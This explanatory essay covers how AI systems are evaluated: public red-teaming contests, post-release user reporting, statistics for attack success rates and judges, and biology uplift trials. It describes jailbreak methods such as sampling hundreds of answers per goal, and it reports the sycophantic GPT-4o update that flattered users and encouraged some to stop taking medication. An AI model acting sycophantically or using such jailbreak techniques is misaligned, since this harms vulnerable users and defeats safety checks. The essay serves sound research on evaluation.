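Most public exercises also test a model only briefly. DEF CON lasted two and a half days and Greenwood lasted two. If the supermarket chain changed its model a week after a public test, the volunteers would no longer be there to test the new version.

Organisers reply that the data outlast the event. Humane Intelligence used the 2023 conversations to create a bounty programme the following year, and IMDA planned to turn its examples into a benchmark because human testing and annotation are expensive. IndiaAI, an Indian government initiative, planned a similar exercise covering more of the country's languages. Reusing the data is a good answer for known failures, but a benchmark made from old answers has the usual weakness of a fixed test, and it can't reproduce the discussion in which Indian participants asked to include caste.

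Organisers have not yet been able to measure progress by repeating the events. Singapore tested for bias in 2024 and for data leaks in 2026, with different models. DEF CON changed its target and its rules between 2023 and 2024. A yearly exercise would need to keep some tasks the same to show whether products were improving. Other reformers prefer to collect user reports continuously after release.

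### Overwhelmed beginners

A participant at Greenwood, who chose the pseudonym Whistledown, told Singh and colleagues that most people in the room were at "level zero to level one" and that the event gave them too much at once: "It's kind of hard to give caviar to a baby." Whistledown wanted organisers to start with simple material and build up gradually, because people can't influence a technology if they don't understand how it affects them.

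Later exercises offered more preparation. The 2024 Singapore challenge gave its cultural experts training, sample prompts and time to get used to the testing site. In 2026 participants practised on an application whose defences became harder to beat at each level. ARIA instead let anyone enrol, then invited only the best performers to the next round. That produces a capable team, but it drops the beginners whom public events are supposed to reach.

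The skill participants need depends on the event's purpose. Someone trying to extract private data needs training, and prize competitions already attract skilled attackers for this work. A parent doesn't need to know how a language model works to say that a meal planner should never suggest a substitute ingredient for an allergic child without a warning. Organisers who want both kinds of contribution could collect them separately, so that people can raise concerns without first having to carry out a successful attack.

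### Who benefits from the data?

Zuri, a community college student at the 2023 contest, valued the chance to shift power and make AI development fairer. But she suspected that the companies were "just harvesting data" while appearing to listen, and that some participants didn't know how valuable their contributions were.

The prizes give her suspicion some support. The three winners each received a graphics card that retailed for $4,500, so the prizes were worth about $6 in total for each of the 2,244 participants. In return, the developers received thousands of conversations showing how people make the models fail.

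Defenders can point to benefits beyond the prizes. SeedAI paid for the 220 students to travel to Las Vegas. One participant said that many of her peers planned to return to college and start projects on generative AI. Another student, Amari, thought the Black community was falling behind in access to AI and wanted events like this to close the gap. Humane Intelligence also published the conversations so that outside researchers, and not only the companies, could study them. These are real gains, but those for students rest on hopes they expressed soon after the event, and nobody has reported tracking what the students did next.

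Singh and colleagues raise a deeper objection, that public events let people evaluate systems companies have already built but not help shape them earlier. Better prizes would not change this. Asking for prompts and bad answers also reduces complicated concerns to labelled data, much as a social media site does when it asks users to choose a category for an offensive post. Many developers would reply that a model is never finished and that public input helps train the next one. That may be true, but it treats public input only as a means of improving models. A customer who objects to a supermarket storing children's health records has not found a successful attack, and has nowhere on the contest form to record the objection.

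The Singapore workshops show that organisers can give participants some of this influence without giving up a structured test. People from nine countries decided which prejudices mattered most to them before anyone typed a prompt. But IMDA had already chosen bias as the subject, and participants had no vote on whether companies should use these models to screen job applicants or tenants.

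## The case for collecting users' reports after release

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model. The updated model was sycophantic: it flattered people, endorsed their doubts and anger, and encouraged rash decisions. Users soon posted examples online, including answers that encouraged people to stop taking their medication or supported their belief in conspiracy theories. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had decided that the model was not behaving as it should. The company changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

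According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and people in a small trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but they did not name sycophancy as the problem, and OpenAI had no pre-release test for it. The company launched the update because the trial users had responded well.

OpenAI had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to its training signals, which may have helped to cause the fault, because people sometimes reward an answer for agreeing with them. A rating shows only whether someone liked an answer at that moment, but in a complaint a person can explain that the answer encouraged a sick relative to stop taking her pills. Advocates of post-release reporting want someone to collect such complaints for as long as a system is in use, arguing that people who use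 the system or are affected by it notice faults that no tester thought to look for.

It is unclear how much users' complaints contributed to OpenAI's withdrawal of the GPT‑4o update in April 2025. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) linked the withdrawal to widespread reports of sycophancy, and OpenAI thanked "everyone who's spoken up about this" in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. But the company was also watching its own data that weekend and might have found the problem without the complaints, though perhaps later.

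### Everyday auditing and its blind spot

Users were finding faults this way long before ChatGPT. In *Everyday Algorithm Auditing*, Shen, DeVos and colleagues (2021) use the title phrase for the ways people detect, understand and question a system's harmful behaviour in daily use. In one of their cases, Zoom failed to recognise a Black man's face and erased him from a video call. His colleague, a researcher named Madland, posted a picture of them both on Twitter, and Twitter's software cropped it to show only Madland. Other users posted their own pictures, compared results and looked for counterexamples. Twitter said it had tested the cropping software for bias before using it.

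Shen and colleagues divide such an audit into four stages. Somebody notices a problem, others hear about it, people form and test explanations, and ideally the company fixes it. Participants don't need to understand the software, and unlike crowdworkers, they decide what to test. They can also recognise harms that a team with a different background would miss. One company spent months removing gender and racial bias from image-captioning software, but learned only after release that the software was labelling mosques and synagogues as "churches".

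These cases show that everyday auditing can work, but not how often it does, because such studies are unlikely to include audits that nobody noticed. Dai, Raji and colleagues (2026) argue in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* that the GPT-4o fault was unusually well suited to social media. It affected all kinds of users, and anyone could easily produce a funny or shocking example. Likes and reposts acted as a rough count, which showed OpenAI that many people had met the same problem and thought it serious.

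At about the same time, people on Reddit were describing severe mental health crises involving "spiritual delusions" that ChatGPT appeared to have caused. Many of these crises had lasted for weeks, so the late-April update could not fully explain them. People described them in long personal stories, which made it harder to see whether they formed a pattern. The press covered the crises in May and June, but OpenAI did not respond as quickly or decisively as it had when it withdrew the April update. Dai and colleagues suspect that the weaker evidence of a pattern was one reason. They also accept a simpler reason, that a company can reverse a bad update within days but cannot so easily fix a harm that builds up over many conversations.

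The supermarket's meal planner could have a fault that would get even less attention online. Suppose it keeps recommending potatoes and bananas to people with advanced kidney disease, who often have to limit their potassium. A screenshot of these recommendations would look harmless to most people. Each patient might assume that the planner had made a single mistake, and the chain might never connect the cases.

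### Reports, aggregation and action

Dai and colleagues propose a more dependable arrangement, which they call aggregated individual reporting. People affected by a particular system report specific experiences with it. An organisation combines those reports over time to evaluate the system, and acts when the evaluation reaches certain results. The supermarket chain, for example, could put a report button under every menu, sort the reports each week by ingredient and health condition, and suspend menus for kidney patients if complaints about potassium passed a set level.

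People who never use the system may also be affected, such as a ChatGPT user's family or a patient whose doctor uses AI to write up appointments. It also matters which organisation collects the reports. A developer knows when it changed the system and can repair it, but it can also ignore the results or keep them secret. A regulator or charity can apply outside pressure, but it sees little beyond the reports, and a charity may run out of money. A business customer, such as a hospital that collects doctors' complaints about an AI note-taking tool, can't rewrite the tool, but it can change its own rules for using it and press the supplier for repairs.

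The US Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS) already collects patients' reports of suspected side effects, along with mandatory reports from manufacturers and health professionals. One report of an illness after a vaccination proves little, because people also fall ill by coincidence. Officials therefore look for illnesses that appear in the reports unusually often, then investigate them and issue warnings.

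The US Aviation Safety Reporting System collects confidential accounts of mistakes and near misses from pilots, air traffic controllers and other aviation workers. Most of them have professional training in what a safe flight looks like. Few ChatGPT users have comparable training in judging an AI system, so a similar reporting system for AI would probably receive vaguer reports and more false alarms.

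Collecting complaints without combining them achieves less. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, an American regulator, passes complaints to the banks concerned, which have to respond. Dai and colleagues know of no enforcement or legislation that resulted from patterns in these complaints, although academics have found troubling patterns in them. AI incident databases mostly collect news events involving any AI system, such as the New Orleans police's use of banned facial-recognition software, so readers can't learn from them how often a particular product fails. Flaw disclosure, an organised way for outsiders to report a fault to those who can fix it, usually deals with faults one at a time.

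Two narrower projects show what combined reports can add. In 2020 and 2021, the Mozilla Foundation used a browser extension called RegretsReporter to collect examples of YouTube videos that people regretted watching. YouTube had recommended a disproportionate number of them, and people who didn't speak English fared worst. YouTube responded publicly but never disclosed whether it had changed anything as a result. FairFare collected pay records from ride-hailing drivers, and the resulting statistics helped the drivers organise and influenced legislation.

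Jessica Dai of the University of California, Berkeley, and colleagues knew of no public scheme for an AI system that had all three parts and was in mainstream use. The case therefore rests on comparisons with other fields and on experiments with old data. Dai is also the first author of the main experiments, so they are not independent support for the proposal.

The proposal also has a political argument behind it. In a democracy, citizens' consent has to continue after an election, and Dai and colleagues think people should likewise be able to object to an AI system once it is running. Most efforts to make AI more democratic ask for the public's views only during development. Still, a report form gives people limited power, because the organisation running it decides what it asks and which results lead to action. The form therefore mainly collects instrumental feedback. Publishing the combined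 results as they come in would give people more to deliberate about.

### When one group files too many reports

Suppose 20,000 households use the meal planner, and the main user is over 70 in 2,000 of them. The chain receives 200 reports, each from a different household, of menus containing food that somebody in the household can't eat. The older households file 50 of these reports, and the other 18,000 households file 150. That is 2.5 percent of older households and 0.83 percent of the rest, so older households report at three times the rate of others.

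The planner may be failing older households three times as often. But retired people may also have more time to complain. Each row of this table would produce exactly the same 200 reports:

| Explanation | Older households harmed | Share of them that report | Other households harmed | Share of them that report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm is three times as common | 150 (7.5%) | 1 in 3 | 450 (2.5%) | 1 in 3 |
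| Older households report three times as readily | 100 (5%) | 1 in 2 | 900 (5%) | 1 in 6 |
| Harm is 1.5 times as common and reporting twice as ready | 100 (5%) | 1 in 2 | 600 (3.3%) | 1 in 4 |

To tell these explanations apart, the chain needs data that don't depend on who complains. Its dietitian could check the menus of randomly chosen households. If she found forbidden food in the menus of 5 percent of older households and 5 percent of the others, the difference in reports would come from who complains. The chain could also ask randomly chosen customers whether they had received such a menu and whether they had reported it. It should compare some reports with the actual menus too, since every report in the table is assumed to be genuine. Usage records would show whether older households ask for more menus. If they do, each of their menus might be as safe as anyone else's, even though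 older households were harmed more often.

Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025), in *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, work out what reports can show without such data. They divide a group's share of reports by its share of users, which gives 25 ÷ 10 = 2.5 for the older households. (The result is 2.5 rather than 3 because it compares them with the average for all users, which includes them.) Somebody then has to assume a limit, b, on how much more readily the group reports. More exactly, the number of reports per harmed household in the group must be no more than b times the overall figure. It follows that:

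group's rate of harm ÷ average rate of harm ≥ 2.5 ÷ b

The conclusion depends heavily on b, which can't be estimated from the reports alone. If b is 1.25, harm is at least twice as common among older households as among users in general, but if b is 2.5, the lower limit on that ratio is 1 and the reports are no evidence of extra harm.

### Why repeated checks need a different test

Chance can also produce an uneven set of reports. An ordinary statistical test might have a 5 percent risk of a false alarm, but only if the chain runs it once. If the chain tests the reports at 20 evenly spaced times as they accumulate and stops at the first alarming result, the risk rises to about 25 percent. With no limit on the number of tests, a false alarm eventually becomes almost certain.

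A sequential test limits the risk of ever raising a false alarm, however often someone checks. One version that Dai and colleagues use works like a series of bets. The chain starts with an imaginary £1 and bets against the claim that older households file at most 15 percent of reports, 1.5 times their share of users. If the stake is fixed at one half, a report from an older household multiplies the money by 1 + 0.5 × (1 − 0.15) = 1.425. A report from anyone else multiplies it by 1 − 0.5 × 0.15 = 0.925.

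If older households did file 15 percent of the reports, the gains and losses would cancel out on average, and the money would have at most a 1 in 100 chance of ever reaching £100. After 50 reports from older households and 150 from others, the money stands at about £410. The chain can therefore reject the 15 percent claim, even if it has checked after every report. If the chain were watching ten groups and wanted at most a 10 percent risk of any false alarm, it would need this same £100 threshold for each group (10 ÷ 0.1). The full method also adjusts the stake as reports arrive.

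Harm to a small group takes much longer to detect. If kidney patients were 1 percent of users and filed 2.5 percent of reports, the same bet would typically need about 1,700 reports from all users to reach £100, compared with about 150 for the older households, who are just as overrepresented. The scheme will usually detect harm to a large group first, which is a drawback if its purpose is to protect people whom other tests overlook.

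Dai and colleagues tried their tests on VAERS reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after COVID-19 vaccination. They divided people into 29 groups by age and sex. The betting test, set to detect groups with more than twice their expected share of reports, would have flagged men aged 18 to 29 after 61 reports, on 23 March 2021. Other tests and settings would have flagged them after 34 to 111 reports. Later research confirmed that young men faced the greatest risk. But Dai and colleagues already knew to look at myocarditis. In early 2021, someone would first have had to identify it as a concern, perhaps from the case studies that doctors were publishing.

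Their other experiment used 2019 records of about 183,000 applicants to three large American mortgage lenders. Nobody had filed reports, so the researchers simulated them. They counted applicants as harmed if a lender refused them a loan even though their level of debt was healthy. When harmed applicants were the most likely to complain, the betting test, at its most sensitive setting, raised its first alarm after an average of 638 reports. The group it flagged first had suffered this harm 1.7 times as often as the average applicant.

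A quicker but less rigorous test sometimes gave badly wrong results. In one simulation, applicants with the worst finances complained the most, and the groups this test flagged first were overrepresented in the reports but had suffered only 1.05 times the average harm.

### Three years of Reddit posts

Social media posts can substitute for users' reports until a reporting scheme exists. In *Three Years of r/ChatGPT*, Dai, Garcia and colleagues (2026) analysed 137,154 posts by 89,346 users of Reddit's main ChatGPT forum, from December 2022 to November 2025. They used a program to group the posts into recurring topics, without specifying the topics in advance, and then a language model to label each post.

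Most of the trends were mundane. People asked fewer basic questions, for instance, and speculated less about the future of AI. But the share of posts about using ChatGPT for therapy or emotional support rose from 0.7 percent in January 2023 to 3.0 percent in November 2025. The share about attachment or companionship rose from 0.6 percent to a peak of 3.8 percent in April 2025. Both trends turned upward around the release of GPT-4o on 13 May 2024. The two topics largely involved different people, and only 364 posts belonged to both.

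The forum posts also suggest how much this kind of use mattered to people. By OpenAI's count, less than 2 percent of ChatGPT messages concerned companionship or emotional matters. Yet in the week after GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o in August 2025, at least 406 of the 1,332 posts complaining about the change (30.5 percent) involved emotional engagement.

Dai and colleagues then replayed the posts in chronological order to see when a sequential test would have detected the growth in therapy posts. The earliest alert came on 29 October 2024, six months before OpenAI withdrew the sycophantic update. OpenAI had already discussed emotional reliance as a possible risk in a safety document that August, but the forum could have added evidence that people were increasingly using ChatGPT for therapy.

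That evidence has limits. Reddit's users are disproportionately young, male, white and educated, and people tend to post about what seems new or upsetting. OpenAI had also added memory to ChatGPT in April 2024, so the researchers do not claim that GPT-4o caused the trend. The trend also does not measure harm, since about a fifth of the posts about therapy alone described a positive effect on the writer's life.

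The replay also benefited from hindsight, because the researchers already knew the outcome when they chose to monitor therapy. Posts expressing gratitude to ChatGPT would have set off an alert at about the same time, but few people would have recognised this as a warning. When the researchers kept the topic definitions that the program had learned by March 2023, there was no alert. A real monitoring team would have to update its topics regularly and guess which of them deserved attention.

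### Who counts as the public?

In August 2026, Dai held a two-day workshop at Berkeley on public feedback for AI. According to *Who is the public?* (Dai, 2026), the central difficulty with such feedback is that each way of collecting it reaches a different public. Records of ordinary use show what people do with a system, but they leave out non-users and seldom show why someone asked a question or what happened next. Researchers running a study can ask about these things, but participants know they are being studied, and the people who sign up may be unusual. A typical academic study pays up to $10 an hour, which is below the minimum wage in 30 American states.

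Who can submit reports affects what a scheme can find. One speaker showed polling in which AI experts and users of Claude were generally positive about AI, while a representative sample of Americans was generally negative. A scheme that collected reports only from Claude users would miss much of that negative opinion. A scheme open to everyone could include it, but most reports would come from people who knew about the scheme and cared enough to write.

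Better records of ordinary use would help correct for this, because they include people who never complain. *Grounding AI Policy* (2024), from the digital rights group CDT, recommended that AI companies try out larger data-sharing programmes and let users donate their records to researchers. OpenAI (2026) has since begun to publish its own measures of how people use its products, under the name Signals.

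Researchers from MIT, Stanford and other institutions created the AI Observatory, which doesn't depend on a company's choice of statistics. It combines 24,521 conversations from seven existing datasets, according to MIT Media Lab's *We still don't know how people are really using AI*. The conversations come from only about 5,000 people, so the collection is far too small to reveal a rare fault in one product.

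Anthropic (2026) has given outsiders access on a larger scale. Teams from Stanford, Oxford and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, each studied about 250,000 conversations with Claude from April and May 2026. Researchers wrote questions, Claude answered them for every conversation, and the researchers saw only the resulting categories and percentages. The Stanford team found that more than half the conversations involved work that affects other people or is hard to undo. Earlier research had suggested that people mostly kept such work for themselves.

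The arrangement protects privacy, but it makes mistakes hard to catch. A badly worded question can put conversations into the wrong categories, and the researchers can't read the conversations to check. They practised on a public dataset instead, but its conversations were more casual than Claude's, and some questions that had worked well on the public data gave misleading results on Claude's.

Anthropic also kept some control, agreeing not to block inconvenient findings but giving its own Societal Impacts team the final say on which data to share. The Stanford paper, *Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* (2026), adds that the company first removed conversations that broke its usage rules, fewer than 5 percent of the total. This hardly matters for a study of everyday work, but a study of dangerous misuse could lose its most important conversations. Anthropic says it shared most of the violations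 it found and withheld those that showed how people had got around its safeguards.

### Harm before the first report

A reporting scheme can't detect a fault until somebody has encountered it, and by then that person may already have been hurt. Dai, Raji and colleagues accept that reporting can't replace other kinds of evaluation, but they present it as a way to find unanticipated problems that testing before release would have missed anyway.

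If developers release changes slowly, early reports could stop a bad update before most people receive it. The GPT-4o update reached all of ChatGPT's users within two days, when 500 million people were using the service each week. Afterwards, OpenAI said it would sometimes let volunteers try a new version first and comment on it directly. But the April trial had also involved real users, and it failed because it measured whether they liked the model. Volunteers will be more useful if OpenAI asks them what went wrong.

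### Skewed and invented reports

Some people will never report, because they don't know they can or because the form takes too long. Others will report things that aren't faults. Dai and colleagues expect the same problems as on review sites, where organised groups flood a product with bad ratings. A small group could distort the meal planner's test. If older households made up 10 percent of users and had filed 20 of 200 reports, 30 invented reports attributed to them would raise their share of reports to 22 percent (50 of 230).

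The chain could make this harder by accepting reports only from customers' accounts and attaching the relevant menu to each one. Genuine reports could still influence one another. The simplest form of the sequential test assumes that reports arrive independently, but a popular post about the planner could prompt hundreds of older customers to complain in the same week. Everyday auditing works because people copy and build on one another's examples, so the chain would need a test that doesn't assume independence. Random checks of menus would still show whether the fault was really more common among older customers.

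Sincere and numerous complaints can also push a developer towards a less safe product. After OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, many users campaigned under the slogan #keep4o to get the old model back. They described it as a companion or a substitute for a therapist and called its successors cold. According to *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), the backlash led OpenAI to restore GPT-4o temporarily for paying users. One researcher warned that such attachment was itself a safety concern, because a model that responds well to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its removal. The users weren't necessarily wrong, since some may have lost support that helped them, but developers can't decide what to do just by counting complaints.

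### Catastrophes that cannot wait

For harms as severe as an attack on a power grid, testing by experts before release has a clear advantage over collecting users' reports. A statistical alarm needs multiple reports, and even the fastest test on the myocarditis data needed 34, which would be far too many successful attacks. The person best placed to report that a model had helped to plan an attack would also be the attacker, who has a strong reason not to report it.

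Reports could still reveal warning signs, much as aviation authorities learn from near misses. A chemistry teacher might notice that a chatbot had explained more about a toxic gas than it should, and one credible report like this would justify an immediate investigation. But the teacher would have to recognise the danger. A full account of the conversation could also help someone make the gas, so the scheme would need a private channel for such reports.

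## What a red-team result can prove

If a tester gets the supermarket's meal planner to suggest cashews for a child with a nut allergy, the saved conversation proves that the fault exists. If the tester tries and fails, that is much weaker evidence that the planner is safe, because the tester may have asked the wrong questions. Much of the disagreement about red teaming comes from this difference in how well one exercise can support different claims.

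CSET (2025) drew the same distinction after a December 2024 workshop with people from universities, government and industry. It concluded that red teaming can prove that a weakness exists but cannot guarantee that there are none. It also warned that people often take a company's promise to red-team a model for safety as an assurance that the model will be safe afterwards. CSET prefers to treat a result as a snapshot of what can happen under particular conditions.

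### How little a clean run rules out

Suppose the chain repairs the planner, tests it on 3,000 randomly chosen customer requests, and finds no dangerous answers. If the planner gave dangerous answers to 0.1 percent of requests, the chance of finding none in 3,000 would be 0.999^3,000, or about 5 percent. The chain can therefore say with 95 percent confidence that the true rate is no higher than about 0.1 percent. This upper limit is roughly three divided by the number of clean trials. But in ten million uses, a rate of 0.1 percent would mean 10,000 dangerous answers. To lower the limit to one in ten million, the chain would need about 30 million clean trials.

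Even this limit holds only for requests like those in the sample. Suppose one request in a million uses a wording that gets past the allergen filter. A random sample of 3,000 will almost certainly miss it, but a prankster who discovers the wording can use it in every conversation and may succeed every time. The calculation assumes that inputs are chosen at random, so it doesn't limit how often an adversary who chooses them deliberately will succeed. It also applies only to the version the chain tested.

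When skilled attackers search and find nothing, the result is better evidence of how much effort an attack takes than of how often the model fails. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, one model released with two levels of safeguards, reports that the company has "not found evidence of a critical severity jailbreak" for Fable. This careful wording describes the result of a search without claiming that no such jailbreak exists. How reassuring it is depends on who searched, for how long and with what access. UK AISI's finding that the time its testers needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to hours is useful because it gives a rough idea of that effort.

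Finding one cashew suggestion also doesn't show how often the planner makes such suggestions, whether a rival's planner is worse, or whether any child would have eaten the nuts. Developers usually try to answer the first two questions with an attack success rate.

### What an attack success rate estimates

In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, published in January 2026, Alexandra Chouldechova, A. Feder Cooper and four Microsoft colleagues ask when it makes sense to compare two such rates. They begin with a hypothetical medical trial in which 65 percent of patients on a new treatment are alive after three years, compared with 40 percent on the usual one. Those figures describe the patients in the trial. Anyone who says the treatment works better in general is using them to estimate outcomes for a much larger group. Calling the treatment "superior" also assumes that three-year survival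 matters more than, for example, side effects or cost.

An attack success rate needs the same two steps. The planner's 15 percent, six goals out of 40, describes one exercise. The chain wants to know something it can't observe directly, which is the probability that a certain kind of attacker would achieve a certain kind of goal. Chouldechova and colleagues define that probability with a threat model in three parts:

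- **The success criterion** states exactly which answers count as failures, such as any menu that contains a declared allergen.
- **The goal distribution** states which harmful requests matter and how much weight each gets, such as allergy and storage questions in the proportions in which customers ask them.
- **The conditions** state what the attacker has to work with, such as ten tries per goal and no access to the filter's code.

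In practice, the exercise substitutes a judge for the success criterion and a list of 40 goals for the distribution.

Two rates are comparable if they meet two conditions. The first, conceptual coherence, is that the underlying probabilities are worth comparing. The second, measurement validity, is that each rate accurately measures its own probability. A precise definition isn't enough to meet either condition. A developer could define an unsafe answer as one that contains the word "hibiscus" and count such answers perfectly, but the count would not measure safety.

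### One try or 392

Conceptual coherence often fails because two tests allow different numbers of attempts. In 2023 Yangsibo Huang and colleagues reported that their jailbreaking method succeeded on 89 percent of goals against a Llama 2 model, compared with 31 percent for an established method. Their method collected 392 answers for each goal, eight from each of 49 configurations of the model, and a scoring program picked the most promising. The established method collected only one answer per goal. The first rate therefore estimates roughly how often at least one of 392 answers succeeds, and the second how often a single answer does.

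The number of tries alone can produce a large gap between two success rates. If each independent try at a goal has a 1 percent chance of success, the chance that 392 tries all fail is 0.99^392, or about 0.02, so the chance of at least one success is about 0.98. The same weakness would therefore score 1 percent if successes are counted per try and 98 percent if one success in 392 tries is enough. Chouldechova and colleagues liken this mismatch to comparing two-year survival on one treatment with three-year survival on another. The two success rates from the large agent contest of 2025, one per attempt and one per session, differed for the same reason.

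Counting a single try fits the case of a parent who asks the planner one question, while counting many tries fits that of an attacker with time to spare. But a difference between two rates means little if attempts were counted differently for each.

The one-try average can also hide an important difference between systems. When the Microsoft researchers repeated part of Huang's experiment with 100 harmful requests, the success rate for single tries stayed near 20 percent in most configurations. The rate for at least one success in 49 tries rose in configurations that made the model's answers more varied. A simple example shows how this can happen:

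| | Success on one try | At least one success in 49 tries |
|---|---|---|
| Two goals in ten always succeed, the rest never do | 20% | 20% |
| Each of the ten goals succeeds a fifth of the time | 20% | Almost 100% |

A developer who looked only at the first column would think the two systems equally resistant to a patient attacker.

The researchers also tested whether elaborate attacks work better than simply asking repeatedly. They put 160 plain requests to a small Llama 2 model 50 times each, and 83 percent of the requests succeeded at least once. In an earlier evaluation of 17 jailbreaking methods by Junjie Chu and colleagues, the best method scored 88 percent on that model, and many of the others scored less than 60 percent. The two experiments used different judges, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, and Llama 2 is now an old model. Still, anyone who claims a better attack should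 first show that it beats repeating a plain request.

Other choices can change a rate just as much. Suppose three attack templates each achieve four out of ten goals, and together they achieve nine. The rate is 40 percent if the tester reports the best single template and 90 percent if the tester counts every goal that at least one template achieved. Testers can also inflate the rate by scoring an attack on the same goals they used to develop it.

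Scores for different kinds of harm are also hard to compare because nobody has matched the difficulty of the questions. If a model faced an easy test on adult content and a hard one on hate speech, its two scores would reflect the tests more than its safeguards. If both sets of questions came from real conversations, the scores would show which failure was more common in ordinary use, but not which safeguard was stronger.

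### Harmless questions and unreliable judges

Even when two tests count attempts the same way, their questions may not measure what the testers think. Chu and colleagues wrote their 160 requests to violate the usage policies of major AI companies. Between 31 and 52 percent of the requests, depending on the model, counted as successes even without any disguise. One request asked for tips on using adult dating apps, which the policies don't forbid on any reasonable reading.

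Chu and colleagues also reported that requests about political activities succeeded more than 80 percent of the time on two OpenAI models, although OpenAI prohibited such use. Chouldechova and colleagues compared the ten political requests with OpenAI's policy and judged that answering would clearly violate it in one case, be borderline in seven and be allowed in two. Several requests only asked whether the model could do something forbidden, and a model that answers "yes" may still refuse to do it.

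The judge can also distort a comparison. Its true positive rate is the share of real failures that it catches, and its false positive rate is the share of acceptable answers that it wrongly marks as failures. When each goal gets one try, the average measured rate is:

measured rate = (true positive rate × true rate) + (false positive rate × (1 − true rate))

If two systems each fail half the time, and a judge gives the right verdict on 80 percent of each system's answers, the measured failure rates can still be 46 percent for one and 60 percent for the other. The judge's error rates below would produce those figures for 1,000 answers from each system.

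| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Real failures | 500 | 500 |
| True positive rate | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| Real failures caught | 380 | 450 |
| False positive rate | 0.16 | 0.30 |
| Acceptable answers wrongly marked | 80 | 150 |
| Total marked as failures | 460 (46%) | 600 (60%) |
| Correct verdicts | 800 | 800 |

A buyer would choose system A even though the two are equally safe, because the judge misses more of A's failures and raises more false alarms about B. This difference can't be seen in the overall accuracy of 80 percent because the total number of errors is the same for both systems.

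Testers who know both error rates can correct the result by rearranging the formula:

true rate = (measured rate − false positive rate) ÷ (true positive rate − false positive rate)

This gives (0.46 − 0.16) ÷ 0.60 = 0.5 for system A and (0.60 − 0.30) ÷ 0.60 = 0.5 for system B. But the testers need separate error rates for each system, so people have to check a sample of answers from both.

In practice, two judges can rank the same models' safety in opposite orders. Chouldechova and colleagues cite figures from Maksym Andriushchenko and colleagues, who used two judges to score an attack on two Anthropic models. A judge that followed fixed rules put the attack's success rate at 24 percent for Claude Haiku and 40 percent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A judge based on ChatGPT put it at 64 percent for Haiku and 36 percent for Sonnet. Andriushchenko and colleagues also noticed that both kinds of judge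 often mistook the distinctive safe answers of an older model, Claude 2.1, for violations.

False positives matter most when failures are rare. If the planner fails 1 percent of the time, and the judge catches 90 percent of failures but wrongly marks 5 percent of good answers as failures, the measured failure rate will be almost 6 percent, and about 85 percent of the marked answers will be fine. Missed failures matter most after a clean run. If the judge catches only three-quarters of failures, 3,000 clean trials would put the upper limit on the failure rate at about 0.13 percent, instead of the 0.1 percent for a judge that catches them all.

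The chain's exercise had this kind of gap. The food scientist reread only the goals the judge had marked as achieved, so she could remove false positives but couldn't find failures the judge had missed. Suppose the judge passed about 380 of the 400 conversations, and she rereads 95 of those at random and finds two dangerous answers. The best estimate is then that the judge missed eight failures in all, which would raise the single-attempt rate from 3 percent to about 5 percent.

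### From a harmful answer to actual harm

Even a perfectly measured success rate shows only how often a model gives dangerous answers, and those answers do damage only if somebody can use them. For biological weapons, researchers have begun to test directly whether people can. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94 percent of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026). That result raised the question of whether a beginner with such a model could do laboratory work otherwise beyond their reach.

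Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, report the largest public experiment on this question. They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience and gave 77 of them, chosen at random, access to the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The other 76 had the internet alone. Everyone first had four hours of training in using language models. They then worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, between June and August 2025.

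The five tasks modelled the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence, with a virus that laboratories use to carry genes into cells. Staff gave participants goals and safety training but no protocols, and the people assessing the samples didn't know which group had produced them. The models ran without the safety classifiers that block dangerous exchanges, so the experiment came close to testing what a novice could do after a successful jailbreak.

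The main measure was whether a participant completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2 percent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). Chance could easily explain this difference. Experts and experienced forecasters had expected 27 percent to succeed with AI and 12 percent without it.

The models did seem to help with parts of the work. In the cell-growing task, 68.8 percent of the AI group succeeded, against 55.3 percent of the others, and the AI group finished about six days sooner. The difference in success rates was not quite statistically significant overall, but it was among people who attended at least 35 sessions. A larger share of the AI group also reached 21 of the 22 procedural steps that the researchers tracked.

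Participants' accounts and records suggest why the models didn't help more. Both groups rated YouTube more useful than any single model, perhaps because a video shows how to handle cells better than text does. The models often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials, and a novice may not notice such mistakes. Two-fifths of the AI group never uploaded a picture for a model to examine. But those who used the models most grew cells no more successfully than the others, so more use alone might not have changed the result.

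This is also a negative result, so it needs the same caution as a clean red-team exercise. So few people finished that the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. In a later analysis that pooled all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The trial therefore makes a very large benefit from those models unlikely but is compatible with a modest benefit or none.

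The setting could have made the benefit look too small or too large. The laboratory supplied the equipment and materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain, but a determined attacker might spend much longer than four hours learning to use the models. METR, where a senior author of the trial was a researcher, adds that outsiders may take months to build tools that make a model more useful. It also points out that the trial covered only novices, and that a team of experts trying to design something new would be a different threat.

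An experiment on computer-based tasks produced a very different result. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices with language models did better than novices with only the internet, and even outperformed experts. Earlier studies had used as few as eight to ten people and usually one model, so Zhang and colleagues tested several models over longer periods. The two experiments are compatible, because a model can help a beginner answer hard questions on a screen without teaching them to keep cells alive. A red team that records an expert-level answer has therefore shown that the knowledge is available, but not that a novice could use it.

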